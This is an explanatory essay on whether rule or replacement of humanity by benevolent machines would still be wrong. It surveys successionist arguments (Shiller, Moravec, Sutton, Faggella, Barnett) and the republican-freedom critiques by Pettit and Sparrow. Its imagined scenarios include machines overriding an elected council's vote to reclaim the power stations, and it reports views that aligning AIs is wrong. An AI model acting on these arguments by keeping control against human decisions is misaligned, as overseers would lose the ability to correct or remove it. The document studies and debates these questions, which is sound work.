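# Arguments Against a World Run by Machines, Even Kind Ones

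## The question and four imagined futures

Philosophers, novelists and computer scientists have long considered that machines might become more capable than people and take over running the world. Most of their writing is about machines that would harm people. A smaller body of work is about whether rule by machines that treated people well would still be bad. Some writers think it would, because people would lose their freedom or their say in the future, or because the world would lose something irreplaceable. Others think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to take over from humanity, even if no humans remained. This view is usually called successionism.

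The question is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, tracing a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that man would in time be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He did not expect the machines to be cruel, and thought people would probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their present wild state.

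Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, much as people look after farm animals because they depend on them. He saw that this argument would fail if machines could reproduce without help, since they would no longer need anyone. Inventors had every reason to work towards such machines, though the prospect seemed remote. His standard of kindness was also low, since he counted sheep raised for meat among the animals that people treat well.

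Butler told his readers that their captivity would be comfortable, but he still called for "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if society could no longer do without machines, this only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The letter is half a joke (one passage considers the courtship of steam engines), and Butler never explains why people who would be better off should fight. But calling their condition servitude is a complaint about their standing, which they could make even if they were well looked after.

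A century later, the comparison was with pets rather than farm animals. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what might happen once computers ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Minsky supposedly said that people might never get control back and would live only as long as the machines allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The line is a warning in the article, where it comes straight after the suggestion that such a computer might put its own efficiency above its duties to people and destroy them. Being kept as pets is the fortunate outcome by comparison.

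Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gathered a good deal of evidence against Darrach's reporting. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. But the specific denials that Muehlhauser found concern another quotation in the article, a forecast that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky later called that quotation "made up". Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal, so it remains unclear whether Minsky also denied the remark about pets.

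The remark has kept circulating regardless. American Heritage (2001) printed a bleaker version, in which Minsky predicts that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". John Horgan, a science journalist, received advice before interviewing Minsky in 1993 that may apply to both versions. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that a former associate begged him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky had said it three times. Minsky was more optimistic in what he published under his own name. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children."

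Rudolf Laine, an essayist who opposes succession, reported in 2026 that Silicon Valley was having a lively debate over whether humanity should continue to exist. He judged that the advocates of succession were still few but gaining influence, especially among those with the most say over how AI develops.

### What the question grants

Suppose that machines far more capable than people come to govern or inherit the world, and that they treat humans well for as long as humans exist. What, if anything, would still be wrong?

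The assumption rules out war, hunger, cruelty and neglect. It leaves open who makes the final decisions, whether people agreed to the arrangement, and whether humanity survives.

The meaning of "treat well" depends on what counts as welfare, the philosophers' word for how well a life goes for the person living it. Nearly everyone counts health, comfort and company, but philosophers disagree about whether running one's own life counts too. If it does, machines that take charge of people's lives have already made them worse off in one respect, and saying that the machines treat people well comes close to a contradiction. "Treat well" therefore has to mean providing the less contested goods: health, safety, friendship, freedom from suffering, and a life that people mostly enjoy. A critic of machine rule can then argue that losing control lowers welfare in some further way, or that it is bad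 for reasons unrelated to welfare.

Many of those other reasons appeal to final value, the value something has for its own sake and not for what it brings about. An evening with an old friend seems worth having even if nothing comes of it, whereas a spare key is worth having only because it opens the door. Someone who thinks that human self-government or the human species has final value can hold that the world would be poorer without it even if nobody's life went any worse.

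Impartiality means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. A teacher who marks her own son's exam by the same standard as the rest of the class is impartial. She is partial when she reads a bedtime story only to him, but nobody minds that. Much of the dispute over succession is about whether loyalty to humankind is more like reading him the story or giving him a generous mark. Darrach's article ends with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who hoped that people and machines could work together without conflict. If it came to choosing sides, he reportedly added, "My loyalties go to intelligent life", in whatever medium it arose. That stance is impartial between humans and machines, though the doubts about Darrach's quotations apply to this one too.

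### The four futures

Critics of machine rule often do not make clear which future they mean, and an argument that is strong against one future can have no force against another. Four imagined futures serve as test cases for these arguments.

In kind custody, humans survive and machines treat them well, but the machines hold final power and nobody can remove them. In an imagined city two hundred years from now, machines run the hospitals, courts, police and power stations. Illness is rare, nobody is poor, and the machines usually take the advice of an elected council. Then the council votes to return the power stations to human control. The machines politely explain why this would be unwise and keep running them, and the council has no way to stop them.

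Revocable delegation has the same city and the same machines doing the same work, but a different outcome after the vote. Within a month, engineers who have kept up their training take over the control rooms. They do the job worse, there are blackouts that winter, and the next council may well hand the power stations back. But humans can in fact reclaim the power, which is what matters. If the right to dismiss the machines existed only on paper, because the last trained engineer had retired, the city would be in kind custody. Butler already suspected that people could not give up their machines. According to the Life article, Minsky made a similar point when Darrach asked why nobody would simply unplug an out-of-control computer: switching off a system that runs a whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

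In peaceful replacement, humanity dies out without force or suffering, and machines carry on alone. Over several centuries, the people of the city have fewer and fewer children, though nobody pressures them to. They lead long, pleasant lives and enjoy the company of machines. The last resident dies in her own bed at a hundred and twelve, while a machine she has known since childhood reads to her. The next morning, the machines water the gardens, rehearse a symphony one of them has written, and go back to planning a voyage to another star. The scenario does not specify whether any of the machines feels anything.

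In gradual change, humans alter themselves step by step until their descendants are no longer biologically human. Minsky described the steps in 1994. Doctors first replace worn-out organs such as hearts, which he called "merely clever pumps". Later they attach new devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the thick bundle of nerves that joins its two halves. Eventually they find ways to replace every part of the body and brain. In one family, a woman might have an artificial heart, and her grandson an implant that extends his memory. Some generations later, a descendant with no living cells might keep the family photographs and think of that woman as her ancestor. The family would have reached this point without anyone in it handing the world over to a stranger.

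Minsky did not separate this future from a different one, in which people build new minds from scratch. He saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them", and borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's term "mind-children" for future intelligent machines. The two futures are worth distinguishing because a chain of people who each choose to change themselves has a link to the human past that a newly built machine would have to acquire in some other way.

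### Giving up control and giving up experience

Laine distinguishes two views that help to sort these futures. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life to experience anything, could still be good, perhaps better than a more human future. He does not object to the mildest form of giving up control. Societies now have to build their institutions by organizing people into bureaucracies, and incorruptible machines might allow something better. But he is troubled by the claim that people should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives.

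Laine was classifying opinions, but the same two questions apply to outcomes.

| Future | Who has final control | Whose experience remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kind custody | Machines | Humans', and perhaps machines' |
| Revocable delegation | Humans | Humans', and perhaps machines' |
| Peaceful replacement | Machines | Machines', if they have any |
| Gradual change | The altered descendants | The altered descendants', if experience survives the changes |

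Peaceful replacement involves both losses, since a humanity that has died out controls nothing, whereas people in kind custody lose control but go on living. Peaceful replacement is still not necessarily at least as bad as kind custody on every count, because a complaint about lost freedom needs somebody alive to be unfree. The council in the port city has that complaint every day, but nobody has it after the last resident dies, so whatever is wrong with the empty city must be something else.

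Gradual change is the hardest future to classify. Laine defines experiential succession in terms of organic life, so by that definition it has already happened in a world of wholly artificial descendants. On Minsky's view, humanity has given nothing up, because the descendants are what humanity has become. Which of them is right depends on what makes a later being one of "us", and the answer differs depending on whether the criterion is ancestry, biology, memory or shared values.

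### Doubting the kindness and granting it

Benevolence is a settled disposition to act for the good of humans. Even a settled disposition can give way, so this report uses the term guaranteed benevolence for the kind that cannot fail. The machines in Butler's Press letter fall well short of it, because they are kind while they need mechanics and might stop being kind once they don't. The pet owners in the Life article also fall short, because they are kind by luck.

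Some objections to machine rule rest on doubts about the machines' benevolence, and better evidence about the machines could in principle answer them. Other objections would stand even if the evidence were perfect. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) makes one of each kind. He argues that people should avoid needing luck to survive, both because the luck might run out and because anyone who depends on the tolerance of superiors is already a slave. A guarantee of continued benevolence would remove the risk that the luck runs out. In his view it would not end the slavery, because a machine that could harm people if it ever wanted to still has them in its power. Political philosophers call this condition domination.

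Sparrow admits that the guaranteed case, in which the ruler is certain never to want to act against people's wishes, pushes intuitions about freedom "to their limits". He allows that people could keep their freedom if the machine were unable to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a mind so much more capable than its makers. He also wonders whether a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent.

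A simple way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to add the words "and this can never fail" to the description of the good treatment and see whether the objection loses its force. The council's complaint in kind custody keeps its force, because the council wanted the power stations back and never feared that the machines would turn cruel. Complaints about lost achievement, the final value of human things, loyalty and missing consent also keep theirs. The fear of depending on an unfamiliar power's goodwill loses its force, at least where the fear is only that the goodwill will run out. In peaceful replacement the added words change rather little, because they secure a good life only for the last generations of humans.

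An objection that fails the test can still matter, because the test assumes a guarantee that Sparrow doubts anyone could build. A defender of machine rule who answered every objection that survives the guarantee would have defended only a future with that guarantee, and would still need to answer people who expect to live without it.

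## The case for letting machines take over

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. Because Shiller describes a peaceful replacement by happy successors, critics cannot answer him just by pointing to the dangers of hostile machines.

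### From sparing future generations to replacing them

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. These minds could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He admits that machine consciousness is probably the most controversial part of this assumption, and defends it only in a brief footnote.

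Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave human failings out of artificial creatures. Human bodies evolved under pressure to survive, not to live well. People grow old and ill, want things they cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. Artificial creatures could be wise, caring and permanently healthy. His argument depends heavily on designers getting the minds they intend. Shiller mentions the worry that creatures smarter than people will be hard to predict and control, and finds it somewhat selfish. But someone could share the worry for the creatures' sake, since designers who cannot control what they build might build something miserable.

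The moral part of the argument starts from a duty that most people accept. Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle says that people should not improve their own lives when the harm to future generations would be far greater than the benefit, even if their choice changes who those generations are. The last clause addresses what philosophers call the nonidentity problem. Suppose a government keeps burning coal. Its decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the people alive in 2150 are not the ones who would have lived under a cleaner policy. A woman born that year in a flooded delta, whose life is still worth living, cannot complain that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. Most people still think the government acted wrongly. Shiller relies only on that judgement and offers no theory to explain it.

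Shiller then moves to the Future Beneficence Principle, under which people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, again even if this changes who will exist. Many people would accept the duty not to harm the future but reject the duty to benefit it, so he looks for a way to justify treating the two duties differently.

Shiller first considers the difference between doing and allowing. A government that burns coal makes the future worse, whereas one that passes up the chance of a better world merely allows the future to be worse. Shiller doubts that this difference matters much in itself. He thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and foreseeing one, and intentions play no part in either of his principles.

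He then considers the difference between lowering people's welfare and failing to raise it. The case of the woman in the delta shows why the distinction is hard to apply to the distant future. Nobody's welfare went down, because the government was choosing between two different groups of people, one with worse lives and one with better. A ban on lowering welfare can then only mean a ban on choosing the worse-off group, which amounts to requiring the government to choose the better-off one.

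Shiller adds that nearly every large policy will do some harm in the far future. If harms counted and benefits did not, people would have to reject policies that were good on the whole, so benefits must carry some weight. This shows less than he needs, because someone could give a future benefit half the weight of a future harm and still approve of most vaccines and railways. But even at half weight, the gain from replacing humanity would justify doing so if it were as large as Shiller expects.

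Shiller thinks people cannot meet this duty by creating happy machines and carrying on as before, because effort, land, energy and raw materials are limited. He expects these resources to support better lives if people devote them to artificial creatures. He compares the decision to the one some parents already face when they can choose which child to have. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that they should choose the child with the best expected life, and Shiller sees no reason why that child has to be biological. He concludes that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives than humans, and use resources more efficiently, people should bring the human race to an end. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should also remove all animal life from Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

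Shiller claims only that replacing itself with artificial offspring is "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do. He leaves open whether it is a strict obligation. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and a humanity that chose to continue might do nothing wrong. His conclusion does not justify forcing extinction on people who object, and it does not require anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end through a generation that has artificial children instead of biological ones, or through generations that each have far fewer children than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring.

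### A worked example

Suppose the planet's resources can support N human lives at a welfare level of 50, or 3N artificial lives at a level of 90. People could also divide the resources equally between the two.

| Use of resources | Number of lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | N | 50N | 50 |
| Half and half | 2N | 160N | 80 |
| All artificial | 3N | 270N | 90 |

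Philosophers disagree about whether the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare or the one with the highest average. The two theories often conflict, because adding many people with modest but pleasant lives raises the total and lowers the average. But in this example, both theories imply that sharing the planet is better than keeping it human, and that handing all of it over is better still, so a critic of Shiller gains nothing by switching between them.

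Whether replacement raises both total and average welfare depends on the numbers assumed. If the artificial lives were worth only 40 each, replacement would still raise total welfare from 50N to 120N, but the average would fall from 50 to 40. Shiller avoids this conflict by assuming that the new lives are much better than human ones and need fewer resources to sustain.

A critic who accepts the numbers has to question an assumption that both theories share. Both count the welfare of possible beings as a reason to create them, but a critic might reply that no one loses anything when a happy life never begins. Shiller calls it extreme to hold that people owe little to future generations, and that view would also make it hard to explain what is wrong with burning the coal. Both theories also rank futures by welfare alone, so a critic who appeals to final value could agree that 270N is more than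 50N and still prefer the human world. The machines' total welfare might also be zero if they felt nothing.

### Shiller's replies to three objections

Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections make life better, because overcoming obstacles has value and a life in which people always got what they wanted might be happy but meaningless. He grants this, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to be bad with money so that financial security will mean more to them later. If some imperfections do improve a life, designers could include them by building creatures that die, gamble, or keep failing to find love because of their own insecurities. Shiller allows that overcoming a self-imposed limit may be worth less than overcoming an external one, but this does little to support the objection, because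 the creatures would not have chosen their limits.

Another objection is that medicine could perfect human beings, so there would be no need to replace them. Shiller answers that it is probably easier to start afresh than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair. Human character comes from a tangle of genes and environment, and removing one fault might cause larger problems elsewhere. He adds that even a perfected human would need food and space, and that farming already takes up much of the Earth's surface. This last reply works only against humans who keep ordinary bodies. If humans changed gradually until their descendants had no living cells, those descendants would need no farmland. Someone who accepted Shiller's aim could therefore prefer gradual change to building successors from scratch, and Shiller would have to rely on his claim that gradual change is harder.

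The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who all have much the same bodies and interests. If natural diversity is what counts, he adds, humanity has done it enormous damage, and a machine population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with his footnote about removing all animal life. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety, and says that a token number of humans could be kept in small communities without departing from the spirit of his proposal.

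The token communities are a larger concession than Shiller suggests. If N is ten billion in the worked example and one thousandth of the resources are reserved for humans, ten million people would survive and total welfare would fall by less than a tenth of one per cent. Anyone who gives even slight final value to humanity's survival could therefore accept the rest of his argument and still reject extinction. But the survivors would be a small minority on a planet run by machines, and would probably live in kind custody. Their survival would not address the concerns of a critic who cares about freedom or self-government.

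Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. He considers doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, especially doubt that anyone could know a machine had a mind. But he warns that critics who rely on this doubt will have no answer if science later removes it. He also invites critics to name something valuable in humans that nobody could reproduce. The obvious candidate is humans' natural origin, but he thinks it is ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue.

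### Other advocates and their reasons

Shiller's case depends on how well lives go. Other advocates give different reasons, and not all of them expect humans to disappear. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, the roboticist from whom Minsky borrowed the idea of mind-children, described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. He insisted that this was not oblivion. He expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then to go beyond anything people know. In *After Life* (1989), he argued that progress would speed up once artificial minds matched human ones, because culture would no longer depend on biological evolution and each generation could design a more intelligent one.

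In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) loosely compared the development of robots to the evolution of animals. He likened the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates, and expected machines to sense and move like reptiles within the decade and to learn like mammals over the next half-century. He complained in an interview with the journalist Charles Platt that people die soon after they begin to understand anything. Platt reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then to displace people as the dominant form of life, but was not worried, because the robots would love people.

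Moravec regards machines as a parent regards children who will do better than he did. But parents can be proud of their children and keep living alongside them. To show that humans ought to make way for machines, Moravec would need an argument like Shiller's about scarce resources.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argues that succession by machines or augmented humans is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

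Sutton thinks the change is inevitable, but he told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and he gives separate reasons for optimism. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust gives rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life to designed things. In his view, people have until now produced intelligent beings only by having children, without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers will understand what they make and be able to improve it. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to justify being open to change. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, he said that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

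When Sutton said that people could choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring, Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that any change should be voluntary. That last condition is hard to reconcile with his four reasons, because if nobody can prevent succession, people's consent doesn't affect whether it happens.

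Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes under the name Beff Jezos, is a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He bases its principles on thermodynamics. In his notes on them, he describes life as matter that has rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy itself. He claims that futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy are much more likely, and that e/acc should speed this process up. In his account, humans have no special place in the process. But a process can be likely without being good. People try to put out forest fires, even though these fires turn stored energy into entropy very quickly.

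Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, cares most about the quality of the successor. On his podcast, in episodes such as *Robin Hanson*, he asks researchers and policy experts what should come after humanity and how people could create a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and wise that a person would gladly let it decide the future of life. David Shapiro, a writer who used to hold similar views, gives a second-hand account of the theory behind this in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He says Faggella values "potentia", roughly the spark of life, and believes that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella's test rules out many possible successors, since few people would gladly hand the future to a machine that only turned energy into heat.

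In 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor", where AI researchers, philosophers and technologists discussed the end of humanity. He said the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool. According to Sigal Samuel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), successionists think AIs could become morally better than people, and therefore consider it wrong to hold the machines back or even to align them with human values. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagrees, and Samuel quotes him saying he wants AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish.

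In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett (2025) asks for less than Shiller does. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which machines kill or rob people, from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but keep their rights and live well. He compares humans to landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance as a class. Many still grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Lukas Finnveden doubted the comparison in a comment on the essay. He argued that other people caught up with the aristocrats by earning wages, whereas AIs are so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to subsistence.

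Barnett argues on moral grounds that a being's freedom should depend on the kind of mind it has, not on what it is made of. If a child may grow up and use her freedom to gain power, he sees no reason to deny the same freedom to an AI with a comparable mind. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and brainwash her whenever she wants something else. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks many researchers approach AI alignment in much the same way. He accepts that people should grant AIs freedom gradually, since they have little experience of how AIs will behave, and that the law should restrain AIs that do harm.

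Barnett's argument also gives humans grounds to object to being kept in the care of kind machines. He says that protecting AIs from abuse is not enough, because children are protected too and still lack many freedoms. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) similarly contrasts treating AIs as passive recipients of care with giving them legal autonomy. If good treatment is not enough for AIs, it is hard to see why it should be enough for humans, such as the council that cannot get its power stations back.

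These advocates defend different futures. Shiller wants peaceful replacement. Barnett's future could be revocable delegation or kind custody, depending on whether humans with very little influence could still reverse the arrangement. Sutton's future includes gradual change. Torres (2026), a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label makes it easy to overlook people who favour gradual change. Torres argues that many of these people reject a takeover by separate AIs but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

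### How common the view is, and why it spreads

Successionists are hard to count because their statements are often vague. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity, though Musk did not say what should happen to humans afterwards. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price calls industry figures who accept replacement "cheerful apocalyptics". The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI developers off the record, found only a few who hope for a world of machines, according to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building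 AI really believe*.

Many more seem willing to accept permanent rule by a kind AI. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to an AI. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so the estimate is best treated as an impression. Williams also reports that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied supporting a handover, but finds the denial unconvincing.

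In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) offers a psychological explanation for the spread of these ideas. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect, catastrophe is a frightening one, and nobody wants to end up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves these discomforts because it lets the people building the machines see themselves as heroes and the end of human control as progress. Kulveit thinks people assemble the ideology from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, the picture of AIs as children, and the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may help spread it when they talk to users about AI consciousness or partnership between humans and machines.

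Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but says that this explanation of its appeal does not address whether it is true. If AI developers believe successionism because it comforts them, their agreement is weak evidence for it, but it could still be true. Shiller's argument does not rely on their agreement, so anyone who rejects the argument still has to find the faulty premise.

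A commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that someone could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom. Shiller also explains his opponents' beliefs this way, attributing resistance to his conclusion to people's attachment to their own species, which he compares to biases about race and sex. That explanation may be correct, but neither it nor Kulveit's shows that the other side is wrong.

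One of Kulveit's direct objections is that successionists defend a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treat the likely forms as good. Shiller's argument supports only the modest claim, because it assumes that people have designed the successors deliberately and well. Kulveit also suggests that humanity should become much wiser before deciding. Shiller has little reason to object to waiting. He thinks the case for replacement would be stronger if the successors could sustain a utopia forever. A delay of a few centuries would then lose only a tiny part of the benefit, while a mistake could lose all of it.

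## Freedom under a kind master

People ruled by kind machines would choose their own work, friends and holidays, and the machines would rarely stop them. Whether these people would be free depends on what freedom is. The best-known argument that they would not be free relies on a theory that its author developed with slaves, wives and employees in mind.

### Doors and doorkeepers

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, defends an idea of freedom that he calls republican because he traces it to the Roman republic. The Romans contrasted the free citizen with the slave, and thought a slave was unfree because he had a master. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit said they illustrated this with a master so kindly and gullible that his slave gets away with almost anything. The slave is still unfree because he still has a master.

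The main rival view is that people are free when nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin, its most famous defender, compared a person's options to doors, all of which must be open, even those the person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees about the prisoner but thinks open doors are not enough. If a doorkeeper could shut any door whenever he chose, anyone who walked through one would be doing so with his permission, even if the doorkeeper never shut any.

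The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two more problem cases for Berlin's view that freedom is the absence of interference. In the first, a slave studies his master's moods and learns to please him, so the master interferes with him less each year. On Berlin's view, the slave is becoming freer. In the second, a colony neglected by its empire wins independence and sets up a government that passes more laws than the empire did. On Berlin's view, the colonists have become less free. Both conclusions are hard to accept. Prospect's *Just freedom* reports that Pettit also uses the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* as a test. Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing, but he has enormous power over her, and few people would call her free.

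The slave, the colonists and Nora are all subject to what Pettit calls domination. In his book *Republicanism* (1997), which Sparrow draws on, Pettit writes that one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. Someone can interfere with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving the chooser about it. A person meets the condition by having the capacity to interfere, even without using it. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her in that respect even if he lets her say whatever she likes.

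Power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense when the people subject to it do not control it. Arbitrary power can be predictable, since a slave who can predict his master's behaviour still has a master, and it can also be just. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled", partly to avoid implying a moral verdict. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to a drinks cupboard and tells him never to return it with less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for a drink that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her, but on her terms, so he does not dominate her. If he ignored her instructions and kept the key for a month because he was worried about her liver, he would be dominating her, even if his worry was justified. Pettit thinks that a democratic state can interfere with its citizens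 as Bob does with Andrea, provided they have an equal share in directing it and would resist if it stopped responding to them.

The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, practising a religion, moving house and changing jobs. Nobody can have complete protection in all of these, so he offers a rule of thumb for how much is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other person's power to interfere. This "eyeball test" depends on the reasons people have, whatever they feel, so a timid person passes if they have nothing to fear. A slave fails it even if he is too proud to bow. A rich woman and a poor one can both pass, as long as the rich woman's money gives her no power over the poor one.

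Republicans accept that a kind master is better than a cruel one. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that the kind master's slave may well be better off, though he suffers domination in the same sense. They would reject improving the master's character as a remedy. The aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is to make him "less of a master". It quotes Frederick Douglass on his own enslavement: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

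### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* puts a superintelligent machine in the master's place. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they have no control over whether it does, even if it never interferes.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices and could defeat any attempt to control it.
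4. Making the AI friendly would change what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
5. A friendly superintelligent AI would therefore dominate people, and they would be unfree.
6. People have strong reason to want to be free.
7. They therefore have strong reason not to create a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one.

The first two steps come from Pettit, and Sparrow takes the third from his opponents. Researchers began trying to make AI friendly because they expected that a superintelligence would escape any restraint, so people would be safe only if it wanted them to be. Someone who thinks people could keep control of such a machine can reject step 3, but would then be defending revocable delegation.

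The obvious way to resist step 4 is to build a machine that asks people what they want and carries out their decisions, like the executive branch of a government. Sparrow sees some merit in this, and accepts that AI can be a tool for reaching people's own goals. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must listen to its citizens and justify itself in terms they accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check its power and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligent machine might listen more patiently than any government in history, but on the assumption in step 3 nobody could overthrow it. The machines that refused to return the power stations gave the council a courteous explanation, though perhaps not in terms it accepted. Even so, nobody could check their power or overthrow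 them.

A machine that could never want to harm anyone is a harder case. Sparrow would call people free only if the machine were unable to turn on them, however certain it was that the machine would never want to. Pettit apparently allows the same exception, since according to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, he accepts that a limit inside an agent can protect others if it disables the agent, as a phobia does. Someone with a paralysing fear of blood is unable to attack people with a knife, whereas a surgeon of excellent character is able to but has decided not to.

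Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a disabling limit into a superintelligence, and warns that permanently fixing its motives would be dangerous because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own. This difference matters to freedom as well as safety. A machine that was unable to act against people's interests, as it understood them, could still keep the power stations because it believed that returning them would be unwise. To leave the council free, the limit would have to stop the machine from acting against the council's decisions. People would control a machine with that limit, so it would no longer be a kind master.

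Sparrow also thinks that life under a friendly AI would fail the eyeball test. People would have a strong incentive to please the machine, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how their superiors might react. These worries are reasonable under an ordinary benevolent ruler but much weaker if the benevolence cannot fail, because people would then gain nothing by flattery and have no reason to be anxious. The council would still have to ask permission, so Sparrow could still appeal to Pettit's definition of domination, but he would have to rely on it with little support from the fear and flattery that make it attractive.

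### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, uses an example about flying to explain why the dispute matters. Most people board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Likewise, if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, people can refuse to build one without estimating how likely it is to be hostile. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that this reasoning is too hasty.

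Luck begins by swapping the machine for God. The argument then becomes that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, so they should not want God to exist. He borrows a minimal definition of God, not tied to any particular religion, from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. On this definition, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and is perfectly good as a result. This God would dominate people even if he never intervened in the world, because he would have the power to.

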